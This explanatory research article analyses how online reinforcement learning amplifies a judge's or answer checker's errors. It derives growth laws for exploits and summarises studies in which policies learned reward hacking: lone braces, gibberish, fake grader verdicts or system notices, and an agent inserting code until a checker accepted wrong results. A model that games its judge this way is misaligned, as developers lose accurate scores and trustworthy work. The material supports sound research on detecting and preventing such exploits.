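# Online reinforcement learning as a search for a judge's errors, and what offline preference training can exploit in fixed labels

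## Judges, online training and offline training

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. To turn it into an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems, developers train it further on ratings of its responses, which makes highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less so. People can provide the ratings, but they are slow and expensive, and even a small experiment can use tens of thousands of ratings. Developers therefore have another model do much of the rating. When that model has learned from human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a language model makes the comparisons itself, researchers call it AI feedback.

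Training raises the probability of responses that the judge rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Which mistakes affect training depends a good deal on how the procedure supplies responses to the judge, and common procedures differ in how they do this.

### The judge and its errors

A *judge* is whatever scores or compares responses during training. It may be a reward model, a network fitted to human preferences that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a judge of this kind for everyday user requests. It may be a general language model with a grading prompt: in the experiments of Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Google's PaLM 2-L reads two responses and picks the better one. Or it may be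 an answer checker, a model that compares a final answer with a reference solution and returns "correct" or "incorrect", as in the work of Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*

The *policy* is the language model being trained. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and most methods penalise the policy for departing from it.

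Write the judge's score as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the score that the response's true quality merits and $e$ is the *judge error*. A positive error means that the judge overrates the response. One of the checkers that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to 63% of their mathematics problems. On each of those problems the merited score was 0, the actual score 1, and the error therefore 1.

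Judge error does harm when it varies between responses to the same prompt; the average size of $e$ hardly matters. If a judge overrates every answer to a question by two points, the answers keep the same order and the same gaps between their scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for the training objective given below, adding to the score any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

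*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two usual explanations for such variation, as they apply to reward models. A reward model may have learned a spurious correlation from its training data, such as one between an answer's length and its quality. It may also be accurate on responses like those it was trained on but unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

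Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so experimenters substitute a more trusted measure, a *gold evaluator*, and hide it from the policy so that training cannot act on it. For mathematics, the gold evaluator can be very accurate. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based program that compares the boxed final answer with the reference, and it agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. For open-ended writing, the gold evaluator is often another model. Guo and colleagues trained with PaLM 2-L as judge and ran their automatic evaluation with Gemini Pro. The two models agreed with human raters about equally often, roughly 70% of the time, so Gemini Pro was no more accurate than the judge it was checking. It was useful because it was a different model, whose errors the policy had not been trained on, but it protects against self-deception only to the extent that the two models' errors differ.

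### Online training

In *online training*, the judge scores new responses while the policy changes. In each round, the policy samples responses and the judge scores them. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*, which is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. It then updates the policy's parameters to make responses with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch. Lyu and colleagues sample 8 responses for each of 32 prompts, so the judge scores 256 responses per round and 76,800 over 300 rounds, all generated during the run.

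Algorithms differ mainly in what they take as "expected". Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score, and the advantage measures how far the outcome beats the prediction. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares each response with the others that the policy gave to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

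$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a checker accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the seven others get about −0.35 each. If the checker accepts four of the eight, each accepted response gets only about 0.94. If it accepts all of them or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The way advantages are calculated varies. Lanchantin and colleagues, for instance, subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

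With the score split into quality and error, the numerator becomes $(q_i - \bar q) + (e_i - \bar e)$, where the bars denote group means. The update depends only on this sum, so it reinforces a response that is better than the others in its group just as much as one that the judge merely overrates by the same margin.

Both algorithms also limit the size of a single update. They compute the ratio between the new and the old probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) and remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, which for Lyu and colleagues runs from 0.8 to 1.28. This clipping restrains each step. It does not stop many steps from adding up, and for that most recipes rely on a penalty. The usual objective is

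$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard GRPO implementation adds it to the loss instead.

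This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not involve the policy, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its score.

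Because $r = q + e$, the weight is the product of $\exp(q/\beta)$ and $\exp(e/\beta)$, so an error multiplies a response's probability. If two responses are equally good and equally probable under the reference model, but the judge overrates one by 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the overrated one ends up $\exp(2)$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. Halving $\beta$ raises the factor to about 55. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however wrong the judge is about it.

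Real runs stop well short of this optimum or aim for a different one. Lyu and colleagues use no KL penalty, and neither do many recent recipes for mathematical reasoning. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever the judge scores highest. The path a finite run takes from the reference model towards such an optimum, and which of the judge's errors it encounters on the way, depend on sampling and chance as much as on the formula.

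### Offline training

*Offline training* uses responses and labels that were all complete before the first update. Each example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the standard recipe, a model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers choose between them. A model can also do the labelling. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) takes prompts and candidate responses from the existing UltraFeedback dataset and relabels them with the preference model PairRM.

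To get from choices to scores one needs a theory of how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. In classical RLHF, developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and then train a policy online against it. The labels were collected earlier, but during training the judge built from them scores new responses that no labeller has read.

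Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, leaves out the separate reward model and the loop. The derivation begins from the optimum above. Take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Every score function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and one can read the scores back off the policy. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of the score is the *implicit reward*,

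$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

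At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss for each pair is $\log 2$. Each gradient step then raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight starts at one half and falls to about 0.12 once the implicit reward of $y_w$ exceeds that of $y_l$ by 2, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less influence on the gradient than pairs it orders wrongly.

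The judge affects this calculation only by choosing which response in a pair to call $y_w$. The label does not record how large the winner's margin was. It also covers only the two responses in the pair, whereas the implicit reward is defined for every response the policy could write. Determining the reward's value for unlabelled responses is a separate and harder problem.

### Who wrote the responses, and when the judge labels them

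Training is *online* if the judge evaluates responses during training, and *offline* if it did so beforehand. A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy, and *off-policy* if it comes from another model or an earlier version of the same one. Guo and colleagues define the two notions separately and give them separate columns in a comparison of six methods. The two columns match in every row, which partly explains why people often treat "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms.

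Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, an older model, assigned clearly lower probability to summaries written by PaLM 2 S than to its own. Labels on another model's responses therefore mostly apply to text the policy would seldom write.

| | Judge scores responses as they are produced | Judge has labelled everything beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Current policy wrote them** | PPO, GRPO, online DPO; best-of-n sampling (without any update) | Offline DPO on the policy's own samples, at the first update only |
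| **Another model or an earlier version wrote them** | Online DPO with older or borrowed responses mixed in | Offline DPO |

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but changes where the preference pairs come from. In the version of Guo and colleagues, the current policy writes two responses at each step, the judge picks one, and the policy takes one DPO step on that pair. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that many methods called online DPO instead collect their pairs in batches between model updates. Those methods fall somewhere between the online and offline columns.

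The upper right-hand cell is nearly empty because pairs labelled before training stop matching the policy once it is updated. A developer can sample the pairs from the model about to be trained, as recommended in the original DPO recipe, but each training step moves the policy further from the model that generated them.

Best-of-n sampling is not a training method, so it fits the table less neatly. A fixed model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. As in online training, the judge assesses fresh responses from the current policy, and an overrated response can win. But the model never changes, so the judge's verdict on one response doesn't affect the next. In PPO, GRPO and online DPO, each verdict changes the policy, which then generates the next responses for the judge to score. This makes the requests to the judge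 what statisticians call *adaptive queries*, questions whose content depends on earlier answers.

A judge's errors are spread over an enormous number of possible responses, most of which no model will ever write. Online training can find a previously unknown error if the policy produces a response that the judge misjudges, and can then make that response more frequent. Offline training has only the errors already in its labels, because the judge doesn't evaluate the policy's later responses. But DPO also changes the probability of responses that appear in no pair, including some that the judge would have overrated if it had evaluated them.

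## How online reinforcement learning searches for a judge's errors

Each update makes the policy's next responses resemble those that scored well, so online training amounts to a search through possible responses in which the only criterion is a high score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to natural selection. It groups the responses to a prompt into recurring types of solution and shows that, under GRPO, each type's share grows or shrinks depending on how its average advantage compares with that of the others. Whether the search reaches a particular judge error depends on how often the policy writes a response that triggers it, and on how far the judge's score for that response exceeds its scores for the alternatives.

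### Why the training record does not reveal errors

A single update does not show whether a score was deserved or was the judge's error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of a whole run does not show this either, whether through a sudden jump in scores or an odd pattern in the gradients, at least when the judge accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones.

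When a judge scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, the training objective equals the overall probability of acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60%. The whole increase may come from correct answers, or accepted correct answers may have fallen from 30% to 20% of outputs while accepted errors rose from 10% to 40%. The objective has the same value in both cases.

The proof compares two situations with the same prompts, judge, starting policy and algorithm, except that every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. No step of the computation uses correctness, so the samples, scores, gradients and parameters have the same probability distribution in both. An alarm that relies on this record therefore goes off as often when there are no errors as when there are many. Moya and colleagues extend the argument to show that no correction based on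 the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of correct answers. This includes a penalty for departing from the reference model, because the penalty is computed from the policy and contains no information about correctness.

The theorem rules out guarantees that hold for every possible definition of correctness. A developer who reads some outputs and knows that a lone brace is not an answer can act on that knowledge, which comes from outside the record. The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose also adds outside information, through audits that reveal the true correctness of some accepted responses.

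### How fast an exploit spreads

An *exploit* is a kind of response that the judge scores above its merit and that training therefore makes more frequent. Its growth is easiest to calculate for an idealised update. At each step, let the new policy maximise its expected score minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from the current policy, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the penalised objective of the previous section with the current policy in place of the reference model, and it has the same kind of solution:

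$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}}{Z_t}.$$

Rad and colleagues derive the update in this form. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient makes the same kind of multiplicative update when every response has its own adjustable parameter. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change.

Let the exploit make up a fraction $p_t$ of outputs and score $r_1$, and let ordinary answers score $r_0$. The constant $Z_t$ is the same for both, so it cancels when one divides the exploit's new probability by that of the ordinary answers. Taking logarithms gives the growth law:

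$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \eta\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

At every step, the log-odds of the exploit rise by the learning rate times its score advantage. Subtracting a group mean from the scores doesn't affect this, because the mean cancels out of the difference between them. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the log-odds rise. A bad response becomes more likely whenever the judge overrates it, relative to a better response, by more than the difference in quality.

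Suppose an exploit scores 0.9, ordinary answers average 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The exploit's log-odds then rise by 0.07 per step. If it begins at one output in a thousand, its log-odds start at −6.91. It makes up half of all outputs when they reach zero, which takes $6.91/0.07$, or about 99 steps.

| Step | Exploit's share of outputs | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.201 |
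| 33 | 1.0% | 0.207 |
| 66 | 9.2% | 0.265 |
| 99 | 50.6% | 0.554 |
| 132 | 91.2% | 0.838 |

Over the first 66 steps, the exploit becomes 92 times as common, yet the average score rises by less than 0.07. The exploit's takeover would look sudden on a plot of the score, although its log-odds rise at a constant rate throughout.

The example assumes that ordinary answers keep averaging 0.2, which is reasonable if the policy succeeds on a fifth of its attempts and cannot learn which ones will succeed. If instead the successful fifth score 1, the rest score 0, and training can favour the successful ones directly, then correct answers outscore the exploit. Under the same law, the exploit's share still grows for a while at the expense of wrong answers, but it peaks at about 0.3% of outputs around step 36 and then declines. Exploits are therefore most likely to spread where honest improvement is slow.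 *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that if a correct answer and an accepted error receive exactly the same score, the multiplicative update leaves the odds between them unchanged.

The timing also depends on the optimiser. In the two-outcome analysis of Rad and colleagues, an ordinary gradient step multiplies the change in log-odds by an extra factor of $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.001 for an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand, so the same exploit needs roughly 14,500 steps instead of 99. Li and colleagues show that, under ordinary gradient steps, when two responses to a prompt have equal scores, the more frequent one becomes more frequent relative to the other. Real training uses normalised advantages, adaptive optimisers and networks with shared parameters, so neither step count predicts the length of an actual run. With or without the extra factor, an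 exploit spreads sooner if it is more frequent or more overrated.

### Exploits that work on only some prompts

The discussion so far has treated each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues measured the effects of this sharing on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, their judge accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, without changing the judge's overall error rate.

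Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong, averaged over problems. When the judge accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the judge accepted a single wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, but the ten runs varied so much that this small rise could be chance. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by about 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs. For a control policy with separate parameters for each problem, the share barely depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

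This happens because a wrong answer gets a negative advantage on every prompt where the judge rejects it, and shared parameters carry that penalty over to the prompts where the judge accepts it. The score advantage in the growth law must therefore include every prompt on which the policy produces the exploit. Li and colleagues derive an approximate threshold under which an exploit grows if the share of its probability on prompts where the judge accepts it, weighted by how strongly the prompts influence one another, exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so an exploit can grow early and shrink later. The derivation needs simplifying assumptions that their trained models violate, and the threshold did not predict which exploits ended above their starting level. The experiment still supports the direction of the effect, though in a very small model on a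 very small task.

### Errors the policy never samples

The growth law describes how the policy moves on average. An actual update sums terms only for the responses in the current batch, so an unsampled response contributes nothing. This hardly matters for an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand, which appears about once every four steps in batches of 256.

It matters a great deal for an exploit at one in a million. The growth law alone would give it half of all outputs after 198 steps, only twice as long as for one that began a thousand times more common. But the policy must write it before the judge can reward it. At 256 samples per step, the first sighting takes on average

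$$\frac{1}{256 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}900 \text{ steps}.$$

A run of 300 steps has a 7% chance of producing the exploit at least once. In this example, if an exploit is rarer than about one in 38,000, waiting for it to first appear takes longer than the growth that follows.

Sampling an exploit once may not be enough for it to become common. It gets no reinforcement if the judge accepts every response in its group. Even if it is reinforced, the model must sample it again before it can be reinforced further, and in the meantime updates from other responses change its probability. Rad and colleagues liken this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of samples per prompt, but they are large with about eight samples, so chance has considerable influence over which of several rare exploits starts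 to become common.

Training therefore never finds a judge error that the policy's samples never trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty checkers, likewise treats a systematic false acceptance as exploitable only if the policy can reach its trigger. The relevant quantity is the exploit's *propensity*, or how often the policy produces it before training against the judge. Propensity can be very low even for simple exploits. Among 174,760 samples from their base policy, Lyu and colleagues found only 19 responses from 14 known exploit families, and none of the exploits took hold in 300 training steps without deliberate seeding.

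A softmax policy gives every string some probability, but a string with probability $10^{-12}$ is too unlikely to appear in any practical training run. That probability can rise during training, because responses share parameters. Rewarding one response also changes the probability of similar ones, including some the policy has never generated. The judge's error on a response has no influence until the policy generates that response, but errors on similar responses can make the policy generate it sooner.

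### Building an exploit in stages

Suppose an exploit needs three features in the same response, such as a confident opening, an invented citation and a certain closing phrase. If each occurs independently in 1% of responses, all three occur in one response in a million. With 256 responses per prompt drawn from a fixed policy, about 0.026% of prompts get at least one response with all three. That figure is the same whether or not the judge rewards each feature separately.

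Suppose the judge now gives partial credit, so that each feature adds a third of the earlier advantage of 0.7, or about 0.23. The best of 256 responses from the fixed policy now nearly always has at least one feature, and for about 7% of prompts it has two or more. It still has the full combination for only 0.026% of prompts. Because the policy hasn't changed, each feature still has a 1% chance of appearing in any given response to the next prompt.

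The gains carry over to training. Each feature appears in two or three of the first 256 samples, so the first update can already reinforce it. Under the growth law, its log-odds rise by 0.023 per step, and it reaches half of all outputs after about 197 steps. By then, one response in eight has all three features. If the judge credits the second feature only when the first is present, training makes them common one after the other. The pair initially appears in one output in ten thousand, but this rises to 1% once the first feature is nearly universal.

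With unlimited samples, partial credit would slow this search down. The full combination would make up half of all outputs after about 255 steps, compared with 198 if the judge rewarded only the full combination. Partial credit helps only when samples are limited, because the parts are common enough to appear in a batch while the full combination is too rare.

Adaptivity therefore helps when the judge's errors allow the score to rise in steps. A judge that only accepts or rejects can still provide such steps if, for example, it accepts responses with one feature on 5% of prompts and responses with two on 20%. Without intermediate gains, training takes as long as blind sampling to find the complete combination. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes what looks like an example. During reinforcement learning against the benchmark's checker, an agent learned to insert increasingly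 complex code into its actions until the language model inside the checker accepted wrong results. An additional check on style fixed the problem. *Gaia2* does not report how the score changed during training, so the role of partial credit is an inference.

### Best-of-n sampling as a search without feedback

Best-of-n sampling uses the same judge and starting policy but doesn't adapt its queries to earlier scores, which limits how much it can amplify an exploit. A response with probability $p$ appears among $n$ samples with probability at most $np$, so selection can make it at most $n$ times as common. In the worked example, training multiplies the exploit's odds by 256 in about 79 steps and continues to raise them.

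The classic comparison of the two methods is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold evaluator was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They used the smaller models to judge responses from GPT-3 policies, either in best-of-n sampling or in PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

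They measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. For best-of-n sampling the divergence has a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 4.5 for $n = 256$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value they tried. The gold scores fitted two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, after which a higher score from the judge goes with a lower score from the gold evaluator. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ and so held out longer. Adaptive queries are thus unnecessary for doing harm through a judge's errors. Enough samples from an unchanging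 policy will do it.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same effect. Gao and colleagues attribute this to best-of-n's local search. Its divergence grows with $\log n$, while that of an unpenalised PPO run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the methods. When they plotted the gold score against the judge's score, the two methods looked fairly similar. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

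This counts against the idea that adaptive queries make each point of judge score more harmful, but it doesn't show how far the search can go. The reward models in that study had errors broad enough for ordinary sampling to find, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare exploits that a policy could reach only through a series of updates. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge strategically, and they cautioned against extrapolating to stronger ones.

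### Adaptive queries in statistics

Statisticians have a precise theory of how adaptive questions can affect the accuracy of answers from a fixed source. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers an analyst who has $n$ random data points and wants to estimate $m$ population averages, each to within a tolerance $\tau$. The obvious method is to report each sample average. This works well if the analyst writes down all the questions in advance, but it can fail badly if the questions are adaptive, meaning that later ones depend on earlier answers.

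| How the analyst asks | Data points needed, up to a constant | Increase from 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance, plain averages | $\log m / \tau^2$ | 2 times |
| Adaptive questions, plain averages | proportional to $m$ | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, random noise added to each answer | $\sqrt{m}\,(\log m)^{3/2}/\tau^{5/2}$ | 28 times |
| Questions in $r$ adaptive rounds, with a special procedure | $r \log m/\tau^2$ | 2 times, if $r$ stays the same |

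Noise helps because it hides the sample's peculiarities, so the analyst cannot tailor questions to them. Dwork and colleagues also give a method for adaptive questions whose required sample size grows only as a power of $\log m$, but it takes too long to run on data with many attributes. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the bounds. The last row concerns how many times the analyst goes back to the data, which also matters when developers collect labels in rounds.

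Public leaderboards in machine learning competitions illustrate the effect. Contestants submit predictions, and the organiser reports how many match a hidden set of labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, consider 4,000 such labels. If the submissions do not depend on the labels, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that one reported accuracy is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth. With the same confidence, the largest error is at most 3.6 points among a thousand submissions and 4.7 points among a million.

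Blum and Hardt then describe an attack in which the contestant submits $k$ random guesses at the labels, keeps those that scored at least half right, and submits their majority vote. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small agreements. With a thousand guesses, the final entry's reported accuracy is about 61% by a normal approximation, but its accuracy on fresh data is 50%. This 11-point error arises even though only the last query was adaptive. In general, the error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

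Their defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The contestant therefore learns little from most submissions, and the error of the best score grows at most like $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. But Blum and Hardt also reanalysed 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard. The bounds describe the worst case for an adaptive analyst, and real contestants often overfit much less.

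Online training similarly combines a fixed, imperfect source of scores with a search that uses past scores to choose its next query. A reward model also has some sampling error, because developers fit it to a finite number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores after optimisation.

The comparison with a leaderboard fails because most judge errors that matter are systematic. On a leaderboard, the error for any single fixed submission comes from random sampling. It is small, and a larger set of labels makes it smaller. A checker that wrongly accepts "{" will accept it every time, so repeating the query measures the error more accurately but doesn't reduce it. Even the first query can encounter the full error, so choosing queries in advance doesn't protect against it as it does in statistics. This is why best-of-n sampling can go wrong too. Adaptive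 training also leads the policy to errors that it would rarely have sampled at the start.

Gao and colleagues work out the case where the judge's error is random noise, with quality $q$ and error $e$ independent and normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then still selects for quality, and the fraction of the gain in score that reflects better quality is $\mathrm{Var}(q)/(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e))$, or half when the two variances are equal. Such noise reduces the gain in quality but cannot make quality fall as the score rises, so the declining gold scores in their experiments must have had another cause. They mainly suspect responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

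Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO with a judge that errs at random. The outcome depends on the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer minus the *false-positive rate*, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If this difference is positive, their model predicts that training reaches the same end as with an error-free judge, but more slowly. A difference of 0.5 doubles the number of steps. Their result assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. An exploit is a wrong answer that the judge is much more likely to accept than the others, and an average over all wrong answers can hide it.

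Experiments show the same division. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that earlier researchers randomly flipped up to 15% of verdicts, choosing new flips on each pass through the data, and saw little damage. Among the studies that *Checking the Checkers* compares, random errors mostly delayed training, but errors tied to a trigger the policy could produce led to a plateau or a collapse. Some judges lack the information to get an answer right, no matter how often they are asked. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a checker that looked only at outcomes did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

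### Search without the judge's gradient

An attacker with access to a judge's internal parameters can also search for its errors directly, by calculating how small changes to the input would change the score and then altering the input in the direction that raises it. Researchers have found misleading inputs for many kinds of neural network this way. Policy-gradient training instead differentiates the policy's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters and multiplies the result by the score. It treats the score as a plain number, so it doesn't compute a gradient through the judge.

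Training can therefore exploit a judge whose workings are completely hidden, including a program or a person that provides no gradient. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests checkers by generating difficult inputs before training begins. It likewise assumes an adversary that has no access to the checker's source code and "only needs repeated reward feedback".

The two searches can also find different errors. A direct attack needs only one input that works, so it can find a string of meaningless characters that no language model would write. Reinforcement learning has to start from responses the policy already produces and move through others that the judge rewards on average, so it may never find the worst input a direct attack would. But if a direct attack finds no errors, the judge may still be unsafe to train against, because the attack may have missed an ordinary phrase that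 the judge overrates and the policy writes once in every thousand responses.

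## Which judge errors trained policies have found

Researchers have measured how often policies trigger a judge's errors in real training runs and how highly the judge scores those responses. The simplest cases come from mathematics, where a policy can stop solving problems and instead write something that the answer checker wrongly accepts as a solution.

### Checkers that accept empty answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues then used a small language model to recheck every rejected answer. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics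 benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But when they trained a policy against it, the checker's scores jumped at around iteration 450, while scores from GPT-4o, the gold evaluator, did not rise with them and later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely better than with rules alone.

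The policy never learned to do this against the original, less accurate model, although that model also accepted such answers in tests. It accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version, and accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original model.

Another possible explanation is that a policy needs only one string that works, whereas those percentages are averages over many strings of the same kind. Lyu and colleagues tested fixed strings and found that the original model accepted a lone brace on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned version on 63%. But acceptance alone is not a sufficient explanation either, because the policy also has to write the string.

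### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in one number. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, produces a certain kind of wrong answer with propensity $\hat p$, and the judge accepts that kind with false-positive rate $\text{FPR}$, then the *exposure* is

$$N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses of that kind per step. It uses only measurements from before training. Their hypothesis was that the policy would first exploit the kind of answer with the highest exposure, and that neither propensity nor the false-positive rate would predict this as well on its own.

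One study measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of degenerate answer, using a fixed example of each kind on 471 problems. Some kinds have no substance, such as lone symbols, gibberish or only the opening words of a solution. Others state that an answer is correct without giving one, or contain text made to look like a system notice or the grader's own verdict.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such answers, so no exposure would have reached 0.03 even against a judge that accepted all of them. To raise the propensities before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with degenerate ones. They made three starting policies this way. For each policy, each kind of degenerate answer replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses so that every kind had each dose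 once. This changed how often the policy wrote each kind of answer but not how often a judge accepted it, so they could separate the two factors.

The 36 main runs used GRPO with the judge's verdict as the only score. Four judges were used in 24 runs, split equally between hard problems, which the original policy rarely solved, and easy ones, which it usually solved. Three other judges, held out to test whether the predictions transferred, were used in nine runs on the hard problems. The last three runs were controls that started from a policy that had seen no degenerate answers. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues collected 200 outputs. They counted an answer type as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

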